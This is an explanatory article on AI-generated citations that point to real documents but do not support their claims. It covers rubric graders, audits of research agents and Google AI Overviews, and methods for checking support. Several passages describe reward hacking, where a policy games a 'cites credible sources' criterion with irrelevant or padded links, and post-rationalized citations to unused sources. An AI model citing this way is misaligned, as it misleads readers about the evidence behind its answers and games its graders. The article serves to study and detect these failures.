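# Real citations that do not support the claim: how they pass citation checks, and how to catch them

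## What an existence check leaves open, and the ways a real citation can fail

Language models now attach citations to much of what they write, and developers use software to check those citations automatically. The simplest software runs an existence check, which tests whether an identifier, link or reference points to a real document. This catches invented references but misses real documents that don't support the claim.

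Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, quotes one such case from the log of an agent, a language model that can search databases before it answers. The question concerned the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines. The answer put vaccine efficacy at about 91% against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited PMID 34407296, a record number in PubMed, an index of the biomedical literature. The record exists, but it is for an ophthalmology study that does not mention vaccines. The efficacy figure was roughly right and the answer named the correct trial, so only the identifier was wrong. Two language models acting as judges rejected the citation. So did a human annotator, not a medical expert, who read the title and abstract without seeing the models' verdicts.

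The case comes from an audit in which more than 99% of the identifiers resolved, so these agents would have scored very well on an existence check. The case doesn't show why the agent cited an eye study. It may have mixed up two numbers, or its training may have rewarded citations that nobody opened. There is much less evidence on whether training teaches models to cite this way than on how often real citations fail.

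### Policies, graders and rubrics

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and is trained on the scores they receive. Researchers call the model the policy and whatever does the scoring the grader. The grader can be a program, a trained classifier, a person, or another language model, which is then called an LLM judge. In a common setup, the policy writes several answers to the same question, the grader scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The algorithm doesn't need the reasons for the scores, so whatever tends to accompany a high score becomes more frequent, including things the designers never thought of.

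For an arithmetic problem the grader can compare the answer with a known one. A research report has no known answer, so developers write a rubric, a list of criteria that the grader scores separately and then combines into one reward. If $c_i$ is the score on criterion $i$ (1 for met, 0 for not met) and $w_i$ is its weight, a usual form of the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

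*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the comparison with a known answer as a special case of this, with a single criterion of weight 1.

A made-up rubric has three lines: "answers the question" (weight 3), "cites credible sources" (weight 2) and "is well organized" (weight 1). If the grader scores "cites credible sources" by checking whether the links lead to articles in known journals, any answer with such links gets 2 of the 6 points, including the vaccine answer that cites the eye study.

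Reward hacking means scoring high on the measured reward while doing worse at what the designers meant to measure. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the example of a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary, which meets the "well-organized" criterion whatever the content. The equivalent for citations would be a policy that ends every sentence with a link to a respectable journal.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes between grader errors, where the grader credits criteria that a stronger judge would mark as unmet, and rubric gaps, where the grader applies every criterion correctly but the rubric leaves out something that matters, such as relevance or factual precision. Citations can fail in both ways. If the criterion is "cites a credible source", an answer that cites a leading medical journal for a claim absent from the article literally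 meets it, so the fault is in the rubric. If the criterion is changed to "the sources support the claims" but the grader still only tests links, the fault is in the grader.

Rubrics in use often combine source quality and support for the claim in one line. *ViDR* (2026), which describes a system for writing illustrated research reports, scores verifiability by whether major claims are "grounded in credible and traceable evidence". A grader can judge whether a source is credible and traceable by looking at the source alone, but has to compare it with the claim to judge whether the claim is grounded in it. *ICBCBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial research, scores source quality and support separately on open-ended reports. How authoritative and recent the sources are counts for 10% of the total, the share of cited statements that their sources support counts for another 10%, and an expert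 rubric counts for 80%. A report full of authoritative, recent but irrelevant sources would keep the points for source quality and lose the points for support, whereas it could lose nothing under a single line reading "cites credible sources".

### Existence, topic, support

Existence checks came first because fabricated references were an urgent and visible problem. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that four large collections of scientific papers took in 146,932 non-existent references in 2025. This estimate counts only the excess over the rate of unmatched references before language models, and it projects the last months of the year from the trend to August. In biomedicine, a Lancet study by Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in one of every 277 papers in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, according to the review *Detecting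 Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026).

Existence checks also take few resources to run. Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references against a locally stored index of titles, and string matching alone settled 95.1% of them. The rest needed a language model to clean up the title or a further lookup in Google Scholar. Jeong overstated fabrication more than tenfold on a first pass by counting temporary server refusals as missing papers, but programmers can fix errors like this once and reuse the fix.

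No index records whether a given paper backs a given sentence, so a person or a model has to open the document, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. Haan (2025), in *SemanticCite*, notes that a reference can be in the databases with correct metadata while the citing author mischaracterizes its findings. The abstract is the easiest part to obtain, but it rarely includes the experimental conditions, the limits of the study population or the authors' own caveats. A careful check therefore needs the full text, which may be behind a paywall. When Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave GPT-5 search tools and had it look for errors in excerpts from legal briefs, it took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, and restricted access to legal databases held back even the best agents. A training run needs scores for a great many answers, many with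 a dozen citations each, which gives a developer an obvious reason to settle for testing links.

Between existence and support lies a middle level, which is whether the document is even about the right subject. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, built a checker with all three levels and describe them as a hierarchy of rising difficulty:

- **Link Works** needs no language model. A citation scores 1 if the page loads and 0 if the server returns an error, times out or blocks the visit, so a perfectly real paper behind a paywall can fail.
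- **Relevant Content** gives an LLM judge the claim and up to 5,000 characters of the page. The judge decides whether both concern the same topic.
- **Fact Check** has an LLM judge compare the facts, numbers and dates in the claim with the page. A claim that the page contradicts scores 0, and so does one that the page lacks or leaves uncertain.

The levels come apart in practice: citations by GPT-5.4 scored 100% on links, 93.7% on relevance and 47.7% on facts.

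Fact Check is a support check, which tests whether the document backs the specific claim it accompanies. It passes claims that are "supported or consistent", which is a little generous because a claim can be consistent with a page that provides no evidence for it. Entailment is the stricter standard, under which a reader who accepts the source text should also accept the claim.

A program can also compare the identifier with the title or name printed beside it, which takes almost as little effort as an existence check. This catches what Liu and colleagues' legal taxonomy calls a "case name mismatch", where the name and the reporter number belong to different real cases. Their example cites *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348, which is the location of *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The vaccine answer might have failed this test, since it named the right trial but gave the wrong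 number. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for verifying scientific references, has a taxonomy made up entirely of such bibliographic errors, in titles, authors, venues and years. These comparisons are worth running, but they cannot detect a correct reference that does not support the claim beside it.

### One invented survey, cited eight ways

In this invented example, a researcher gives one questionnaire to 120 nurses at a single hospital, and the nurses who walk daily report better sleep than those who do not. The researcher does not measure anyone's sleep or ask anyone to change their habits. The example also includes three other papers, on corrosion in ship hulls, how night shifts disturb nurses' sleep, and how far nurses walk during a shift. All four papers are real within the example, so every version below passes an existence check.

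| Version | Claim | Document cited | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | In a survey of 120 nurses, those who walked daily reported better sleep. | Nurse survey | Nowhere |
| Wrong source | Same as the honest version | Ship-hull paper | Topic |
| On topic but unsupporting | Same as the honest version | Night-shift paper | Support |
| Stacked | Same as the honest version | Nurse survey, night-shift paper, walking-distance paper | Support, for two of the three documents |
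| Partly supporting | In a survey of 120 nurses, those who walked daily reported better sleep and took fewer sick days. | Nurse survey | Support, for the sick days |
| Overstated | Daily walking improves sleep. | Nurse survey | Support |
| Contradicted | In a survey of 120 nurses, those who walked daily reported worse sleep. | Nurse survey | Support |
| Unused source | Same as the honest version | Nurse survey, which the model attached after answering from memory | Nowhere |

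The wrong-source citation is the crudest of these failures, and a topic check should catch it. The PMID case is an example. Jeong uses only two levels, existence and support, and applies the label "wrong-paper" to any real paper that does not support its claim, whether the paper is about eyes or vaccines. That category is broader than wrong-source citations, which matters when choosing a check, because a topic check catches the ship-hull paper but misses the night-shift paper.

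The night-shift paper can also fool people. It is about nurses and about sleep, and a reader who skims the title has no reason to stop. Jeong considered this as one explanation of why the human annotator accepted many citations that the LLM judges had rejected: the annotator may have taken a matching topic for support. (The other explanation is that the judges were too strict, and only domain experts could decide between the two.)

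Stacking differs in that one of the cited documents does support the claim. The other two are padding, but a reader who sees three references may well assume that the claim has three independent confirmations. A grader that counts references rewards the padding, and one that accepts a claim as soon as any source supports it does not penalize the padding. A related kind of padding puts sound citations where nobody needs them. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) show an answer to a question about how long a character named Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has five citations on the word "novel" and on the title, which are of little use to someone who already gave the title in the question. It has none on "three months", the fact the user asked for. Common scoring methods average over all the citations present, so many easy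 citations like these can skew the result, as Wallat, Heuss and colleagues point out.

Partly supporting and overstated citations both start from the right document, and people often group them together. A checker that splits sentences into single statements can separate the supported part of the sick-days claim from the unsupported part. It can't do that with "Daily walking improves sleep," which generalizes from nurses to everyone, treats reported sleep as actual sleep, and treats a correlation as a cause. Human authors overstated their sources long before language models existed. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the letter that Porter and Jick published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1980, which later authors widely cited as evidence that opioids carry a low risk of addiction. The letter was real and on topic, so it would have passed both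 an existence check and a topic check.

The contradicted version differs from the accurate one only in saying "worse" instead of "better", so any method that relies on shared vocabulary will rate it as an excellent match. But anyone who reads the survey's main result will see the error at once.

The last failure is the unused source, where nothing on the page is wrong. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document was also among those the model retrieved and influenced the statement. In their example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany. If it knows this from training, it can produce the answer first and then look for a document that agrees, which they call post-rationalization. If it finds a page stating that Berlin is the capital, the citation looks the same as a faithful one. If it instead picks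 a page about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is on topic but doesn't support the claim.

They tested for the habit in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They took short phrases from its answers, typically two to four tokens (words or pieces of words), pasted each phrase into a different document and asked the question again. When the original statement reappeared, the model cited the doctored document in 12% of cases if that document was chosen at random, and in 57% if it was one the model had rated relevant but had not cited before. The abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations", which overstates the result. The 57% is the share of doctored documents that the model cited, not the share of ordinary citations that point to documents it had not used. The result is good evidence that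 this 2024 model matched words when choosing what to cite, but weaker evidence about where its answers came from.

Whether citing a source the model didn't use counts as a failure depends on what the reader wants from the citation. It does no harm if the reader only needs to know that nurses who walk report better sleep. But it misleads a reader who takes the citation as an account of how the model reached its answer, and comparing the claim with the survey won't reveal the problem.

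### How published schemes sort the same failures

Researchers in several fields distinguish, in different terms, between whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim. A test for one cannot replace a test for the other. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes locating a source and attributing a claim to it as distinct capabilities. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates existence failures from faithfulness failures, and observes that existing benchmarks for research agents test support without first verifying that the links exist.

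The legal version of the distinction grew out of a dispute over advertising, in which vendors of commercial legal research tools used the word "hallucination" in incompatible ways. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such tools in *Hallucination-Free?*, judging whether each answer was correct and, if so, whether it was grounded. Suppose a user asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes", with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, is grounded. "Yes" with no citation is ungrounded. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, the case behind the police warning about the right to remain silent, is misgrounded, because the answer is true and the case is real but has nothing to do with same-sex marriage. They define a hallucination as either a false statement or a false assertion that a source supports a statement.

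LexisNexis, which sells AI legal research tools, had promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. That promise holds only if "hallucination" means fabrication alone. *Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools* points out that, by this definition, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every query would also be free of hallucinations. The paper argues that misgrounded citations may be more dangerous than invented cases, because to spot one, a reader has to click through, read the source, weigh its authority and compare it with the claim. The argument is plausible, and Jeong makes a similar one for medicine but labels it a hypothesis. Neither work measured how readers respond to the two kinds of error.

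Misgrounding covers the ship-hull paper, the night-shift paper, and misreadings of the right source. The legal tests also turned up a failure that the nurse example lacks. One tool answered a question about abortion law using *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned, but it relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The text of *Reynolds* may well entail the tool's answer, but the answer is still wrong as law. An entailment check tests whether a claim follows from its source, not whether the source should be believed, which is why *ICBCBench* scores source quality separately.

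He and colleagues give the most detailed classification for scientific papers, though their main proposal is claim normalization, a method of rewriting the citing sentence before checking it. They rank six categories, and when more than one fits, the annotator assigns the highest-ranked. Unrelated, peripheral, misreported and contradicted are major errors, partially supported is a minor error, and accurate is no error. Three annotators with backgrounds in information science applied the categories to 1,444 citations and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.748, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. So people can apply these distinctions fairly consistently, though they sometimes disagree.

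Most of the nurse versions fit one of the scheme's categories. The ship-hull paper is unrelated, the night-shift paper is peripheral, the "worse sleep" claim is contradicted, and the claim about sick days is partially supported. A sentence giving the number of nurses as 210 would count as misreported, a category for wrong values and interpretations, but it could equally count as contradicted, since the survey gives the number as 120. Stacking has no category, because the scheme applies to one citation marker at a time. The survey would count as accurate and the two padding papers as peripheral, but the verdicts would not show that all three were cited for the same claim. The unused source counts as accurate.

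The overstated version, "Daily walking improves sleep," is harder to grade. The scheme from He and colleagues lists over-generalization and overstated strength under "partially supported," which makes this a minor error. But the definition of that category also requires the source to clearly support at least one proposition in the claim. This claim contains only one, that walking causes better sleep, and the survey cannot establish it. An annotator who applied the requirement strictly would have to grade the error as major. The minor grade is also debatable because the causal claim would mislead a nurse deciding whether to take up walking more than a misprinted sample size would, yet the scheme ranks a misprinted sample size as major.

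Haan has the same difficulty with four classes: supported, partially supported, unsupported and uncertain. His worked examples include three overstatements, each classed differently. He classes the claim that exercise guarantees a 50% cut in cardiovascular risk as partially supported, where the source reports a cut of up to 50% in some studies. He classes the claim that coffee cures cancer as unsupported, where the source reports inconclusive evidence that some compounds may lower the risk of certain cancers. He classes the claim that vitamin D prevents all cases of osteoporosis as uncertain, where the source reports that effectiveness varies with age, dosage and prior deficiency. There is a reason for each classification, but together they give no clear rule for how far a claim may go beyond its source before its class changes. Two graders could read the whole nurse survey, understand it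 fully, and still score "Daily walking improves sleep" differently.

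## How often real citations fail to support the claim

The share of real citations that fail to support their claims ranges from under 10% to over 60% across audits. Some of that spread comes from differences between models, but a lot of it comes from how the auditors counted.

### People misquote their sources too

Medical researchers have counted misquotations in journals since the 1980s, and their counts give a baseline for language models. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that compared 32,074 quotations with their sources. A quotation here is any claim with a reference attached, whether or not it repeats the source's words. The review estimates that 16.9% of quotations contain an error (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%) and that 8.0% contain a major one. An early study classified the claim that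 "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome as a major error because the cited sources did not mention the syndrome. A minor error in the same study was "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The total error rate also includes secondary quotations, where an author cites a review for a finding that the review took from another paper.

The error rate has not improved over the decades. It varies widely between studies, and the 95% prediction interval for a new study runs from 5% to 46%.

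Ten years earlier, the same two researchers had published a much higher total, 25.4%, in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015). The figure fell because the errors were counted differently, not because authors became more careful. Many of the original studies divide the number of wrong quotations by the number of references checked, but authors quote each reference about 1.56 times on average. If reviewers check 100 references, find 156 quotations of them and judge 25 of those wrong, the error rate is 25% per reference but 16% per quotation. When Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations where it was missing and reanalyzed the 28 studies in their 2015 review, they got 17.0%. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, had already made a similar correction to 15 studies and got 14.5%, leaving out secondary quotations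 where the data allowed it.

Invented references are far rarer in published papers than real ones that don't support the claim. According to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature*, the Lancet study by Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000.

### Agents answering biomedical questions

Jeong's audit, which found the vaccine answer that cited an eye study, covers three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download): GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. Each could use ten biomedical search tools over up to ten rounds before answering an unsettled research question. The models produced 4,863 citations in total, of which about 35, or 0.7%, did not lead to any source.

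Jeong then used GLM-5.1 to judge, from titles and abstracts, whether each of 4,649 real citations supported the claim. It rated 37.4% as supporting, 46.7% as partly supporting and 15.9% as not supporting. Opus-4.7, a model from a different developer, rejected 10.6% of nearly the same set. The nearest human figure is the 8.0% rate of major errors in medical papers. So these agents did worse than human authors, perhaps up to twice as badly, but the comparison is rough because the human authors were writing for journals with editors and reviewers and weren't restricted to unsolved questions.

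The pooled rates mostly reflect DeepSeek-V4, which produced 72% of the citations. As judge, GLM-5.1 rejected 13.1% of DeepSeek-V4's citations, 20.2% of Qwen3.6's and 56.7% of its own. Weighting the three models equally would raise its overall rejection rate from 15.9% to 30.0%. GLM-5.1 was stricter than Opus-4.7 on the other two models' citations but more lenient on its own, of which Opus-4.7 rejected 64.9%. This could be favoritism, but GLM-5.1 contributed only 97 real citations, too few to support a firm conclusion.

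The two judges, GLM-5.1 and Opus-4.7, agreed on whether to reject a citation with a kappa of 0.755 on a sample of 118. That is about as good as the human raters in the quotation studies, who averaged 0.73 where the studies reported it. But two judges can agree and both be wrong, and these two rejected more citations than a non-expert human annotator did. Out of 50 citations, the annotator rejected 6, GLM-5.1 rejected 18 and Opus-4.7 rejected 11. Kappa with the annotator was only 0.29 for GLM-5.1 and 0.51 for Opus-4.7. Jeong deliberately filled that sample with rejected and disputed citations, so none of these counts is a population rate. Both judges rejected five of the annotator's six, so the clear failures look real, but the many borderline cases remain uncertain.

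The worst citations in the audit came from reference answers that a language model had written for the benchmark. Nearly all of their PubMed identifiers resolved, but the judge marked about 74% of roughly 360 citations as not supporting their claims. Opus-4.7 gave almost the same rate on a subset. Jeong used these answers only as background when drafting rubrics and never scored agents against them. A developer who rewarded a model for citing the same papers as such an answer would mostly be rewarding citations that don't support their claims.

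Jeong's rubrics also had a criterion for whether an answer backs its claims with real evidence. Across 879 answers, those that met this criterion were not detectably more or less likely to contain a citation that didn't support its claim. Of the answers that met it despite containing such a citation, 73% also had one that did support its claim. A grader that looks for some evidence in the answer will find the supporting citation and give credit despite the other one.

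Newer and more capable models still make the eye-study mistake. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarizes a study by Shin and colleagues, who had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 cardiology reviews with web search turned on. They compared all 8,050 references with PubMed and found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's. In 77% of the problem cases, a valid PubMed identifier led to a different article; 0.6% were pure fabrications. Yesil Science describes this as "real papers cited for claims they never actually made", which goes further than the check it reports, because the paper the model meant to cite may support the claim even if the identifier leads to the wrong one.

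Shi et al., in *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, found that six medical AI research systems still hallucinated between 2.9% and 36.8% of the references in their manuscripts, depending on the system. The 0.7% fabrication rate in Jeong's audit therefore applies to three agents with good search tools, not to medical AI in general.

### Agents writing reports from the web

Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers tested 14 models as deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report with links. Eleven were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their links worked at least 94% of the time and led to a page on the right topic at least 80% of the time, but the page supported the facts less often. The lowest rate was 38.9%, for GPT-5 Mini, even though 99.3% of its links worked, and the highest was 76.8%, for Claude Opus 4.5. The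 three open-weight models mostly failed to produce a cited report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, so these rates may be out of date.

The sample may also be smaller than the 130 queries the paper lists. The completion rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are all multiples of 1/30, and no number of successes out of 130 gives 83.3%. Each model was probably tested on 30 queries or a multiple of 30. To calibrate the LLM judge, the team reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, a modest number given that GPT-5 Mini alone produced 1,272 cited passages. The paper does not report how often the reviewers agreed with the judge.

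In a second experiment, they varied the number of tool calls that two of the models could make before writing. The share of citations that passed the fact check fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

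The rates of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout, while GPT-5.4's rate of factual support fell by more than three quarters. A developer who tracked only the first two measures would have missed the drop.

The abstract describes the decline as "approximately 42%". This is the average of two drops, 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. Relative to where each model started, the drops are 79% and 28%.

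Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model that has retrieved more pages is more likely to mix up which page a fact came from. That is plausible, but more searching may also change the report in other ways, such as making it longer or leading it to include more specific claims, which are harder to support. The paper doesn't give the number of citations at each setting, and a report written after two tool calls probably has few, so the high starting figures could be based on small samples.

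GPT-5.4's results are also odd. Nearly all of its decline happens in two steps, between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150. In the main benchmark, where the closed models made 73 to 211 tool calls, it scored 47.7%, higher than its score at any limit of 10 or more calls in this experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 declined more steadily, and its score at the highest limits is close to its 54.2% in the main benchmark. Claude's 22-point drop is probably the better estimate of the effect's size.

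Working links were less common among the models of 2025. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested about 23,000 links from ten of them and found that 5% to 18% did not resolve, depending on the model. About 16.2% of the links from the two deep research agents were dead, compared with 6.8% from the models that ran a single search. Google's agent accounts for most of that gap. It gave 113 links per query, 18.5% of them dead, while OpenAI's gave 41, 10.1% of them dead.

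The researchers looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to check whether it had once led to a real page. They classed a link as hallucinated if the archive had no copy, which gave rates of 3% to 13%. These rates would also include any real pages that the archive never saved. In a separate test, three models could call a link checker while writing, and the share of broken links fell from between 4.9% and 16.0% to below 1%. A model can avoid broken links without understanding the pages, so this improvement doesn't show whether the pages support the claims.

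### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries, with links, that Google places above its ordinary search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. They had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into 98,020 single claims and compare each claim with the text of all the pages its overview cited. The pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. For 7.0% of all claims, none of the pages covered the point; for 2.7%, a page contradicted the claim; and for 1.4%, the cited pages conflicted with one another.

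Their validation is more convincing than Onweller and colleagues'. Two people relabeled 100 verdicts, 20 from each of the five categories, and the model's verdict matched theirs on 98. In the other two, the model's verdict was too favorable to the citation.

Citations supported claims most often in health (94.8% of claims) and politics (93.7%), where errors would do the most harm. Across the whole sample, though, the credibility of the cited websites had almost no correlation with whether the pages supported the claims ($r \approx 0.045$). A developer would therefore learn almost nothing about support from a rubric score for "cites credible sources".

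An overview contains about 13 claims on average, so even with a low failure rate per claim, 58.1% of overviews had at least one unsupported claim. This helps explain the high rate of unsupported answers that the AI company Oumi found when it tested AI Overviews for the New York Times on 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, while the share of correct answers that could not be verified from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. Oumi's summary is that about half of overviews contain facts that their sources do not support, which is close to the 58.1%.

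Google rejected the Oumi study, objecting that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that Oumi used its own AI model, HallOumi, to grade another AI (The Deep View, *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026). The first objection matters mostly for the accuracy figures, since a faulty answer key doesn't change what is on the linked pages. The second also applies to the support figures.

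### Why the rates differ so much

The audits count different things, as the table shows.

| Audit | What it counts | What fails | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baethge and Jergas | Quotations in medical papers | Any error (major errors only) | 16.9% (8.0%) |
| Jeong | Single citations | No support, under two judges | 15.9%, 10.6% |
| Onweller and colleagues, closed models | Pairs of a passage and a link | Fact contradicted, absent or uncertain | 23% to 61% |
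| Xu and colleagues | Single claims, each against all cited pages | Contradicted, conflicting or absent | 11.0% |
| Oumi, Gemini 3 | Correct answers | Linked pages cannot verify the answer | 56% |

Partial support makes the largest difference. Jeong's headline rate counts a citation as failed only if the judge rejected it outright. Suppose that a partly supporting citation counts as failed too. With the same citations and the same verdicts from GLM-5.1, the failure rate becomes

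$$15.9\% + 46.7\% = 62.6\%$$

or about 2,910 citations instead of 739. Opus-4.7 called 28.1% partly supporting, so its rate goes from 10.6% to 38.7%. The two judges are 5 points apart under the first rule and 24 points apart under the second. The kappa of 0.755 covers only the decision to reject, so it gives no assurance about where either judge drew the line between partial and full support.

Neither rule is obviously right. Some partly supporting citations support half of the sentence, like the nurse survey cited for both better sleep and fewer sick days. Others provide almost no support. Jeong had 25 of them judged again with only yes or no allowed, counting support from the wrong population or in the wrong direction as a no, and 10 of the 25 failed. From this, Jeong puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 25%. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 25 citations,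 but I would not expect a careful reader to arrive at either 15.9% or 62.6%.

Onweller and colleagues allow only two verdicts, so a passage with one supported fact and one unsupported fact will often fail. Xu and colleagues avoid much of this problem by splitting sentences into single facts. They accept "vague" support, where a page backs the claim only in broader terms, but failing those claims too would raise their failure rate from 11.0% to just 15.4%.

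None of these three audits has a separate category for overstated claims, so they don't measure how common claims like "Daily walking improves sleep" are. Smaller manual reviews do find overstatement. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (2026), reviewers of AI-drafted updates to a lymphoma guideline counted 62 errors in GPT's draft and 36 in Gemini's. Both models described modest treatment effects as "practice-changing", and Gemini often presented early-phase results as the standard of care.

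The measured failure rate could also depend on how much text the judge reads. An abstract may omit the result that a claim relies on, so judging from abstracts alone could count too many citations as failures. But when Jeong repeated the check on the full text of 149 papers, the failure rate was 16.1%, almost the same as before. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, so it rules out a large effect but not a small one. Onweller and colleagues' relevance judge was given at most the first 5,000 characters of a page, often little more than the introduction. They don't give a limit for the fact check, but if it was the same, facts further down the page would have counted as absent.

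A program has to decide which words a citation is meant to support before it can judge the citation, and mistakes at this step look just like bad citations. In Jeong's first pass, about 11% of the extracted claims were bare fragments of references. The judge marked them as unsupported because they contained no claim to assess, until Jeong extracted them again. Onweller and colleagues' program attaches a link to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage. If a model writes three sentences of background and then one sentence with a link, the linked page has to support all four. In the AI Overviews study, the extraction step missed about 17% of the facts in a sample of 100 overviews, so the judge never assessed them.

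Matching claims to sources more loosely lowers the measured failure rate. Xu and colleagues pass a claim if any page cited in the overview supports it, and the median overview cites eight pages. A claim can therefore pass even if the link beside it does not support it, whereas Onweller and colleagues would fail that citation. This difference alone could explain a good part of the gap between Xu's 11% and Onweller's 23% to 61%.

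Auditors also cannot open some cited pages. Xu and colleagues did not collect text from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, which supplied 14.2% of the links. Many of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the failure rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Pages can also change before they are checked. Only 48% of claims passed in the climate category, which is largely weather searches, mostly because the forecasts had changed by the time the crawler reached the pages, often hours or days later.

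## Checking support step by step

Most automatic support checks follow a design from 2023. Liu, Zhang and Liang asked people to judge whether the pages cited by four AI search engines supported the engines' answers (*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, 2023). A month later, Gao, Yen and colleagues replaced the human judges with a classifier in ALCE, a benchmark that scores answers with citations (*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, 2023).

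A full check splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one to make sense on its own. It then identifies the citations that cover each claim, fetches the sources, selects passages, and uses a model to assess whether those passages support the claim. Finally, it combines the verdicts into a score. A mistake at any step can make the check accept a citation that doesn't support its claim (a false pass) or reject one that does (a false alarm).

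ALCE avoids several of these steps. The model under test receives a question and a few passages of 100 words each from a fixed collection, such as a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and cites the passages by number. The checker doesn't have to download sources or search long documents, which anyone checking research reports or scientific papers has to do.

### Splitting the answer into claims

ALCE usually treats each sentence as one claim. This takes no effort, but a sentence can contain several claims, such as "Nurses who walk daily sleep better and take fewer sick days." If the source supports only one of these claims, the whole sentence counts as unsupported.

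Finer splitting usually needs a language model, which can miss claims. A missed claim is never checked, so any bad citation attached to it passes. Han, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this step in *DEER*. GPT-5.2 found 96% of the claims that human annotators had marked. GPT-5-mini, working through larger batches of sentences, found 91% at about a sixteenth of the cost, and they chose this cheaper option. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) accepts far more omissions to limit costs. Its system picks one important statement per 10,000 characters of a paper, up to ten, and then up to three more that look suspicious.

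The checker also has to decide which sentences need a source. Liu, Zhang and Liang wanted one for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic". Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, considered this kind of rule too strict for common knowledge and for transitions such as "Next, I will answer the question". They ignore an uncited sentence if the retrieved passages, taken together, do not support it. An invented claim with no citation also meets this condition, so the exemption lets fabrications through.

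*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts statements by where their content came from. Annotators traced 87.0% of statements to the retrieved passages, 9.3% to earlier parts of the answer, 3.1% to the model's own knowledge and 0.6% to the user's question. Only statements from the retrieved passages count toward the citation score. This leaves a similar gap, because a false statement from the model's memory doesn't count either.

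### Making each claim stand alone

A sentence from the middle of an answer may be unclear by itself. Xu, Qi and colleagues give the example "It establishes the concept of inertia", which ALCE's method sends to the classifier without explaining what "It" is. The missing context mostly leads to false alarms. *DnDScore* (2024) compared verdicts on the same claims before and after adding context, and 16.25% of the verdicts changed from unsupported to supported, while 3.26% changed the other way. Nearly half of the changes to "supported" involved replacing a pronoun.

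It is less clear how much context to add. In an example from *Molecular Facts* (2024), replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" is not enough to identify the person, so the claim needs "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer". But the source then has to confirm her nationality and profession too, so the paper recommends adding as little as possible. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that missing context matters only if adding it would reverse the verdict. For example, an extracted claim might say that John Smith supports government regulations but leave out which ones. A checker might find that he opposes rules on AI or healthcare and call the claim false, although the original sentence was about other regulations.

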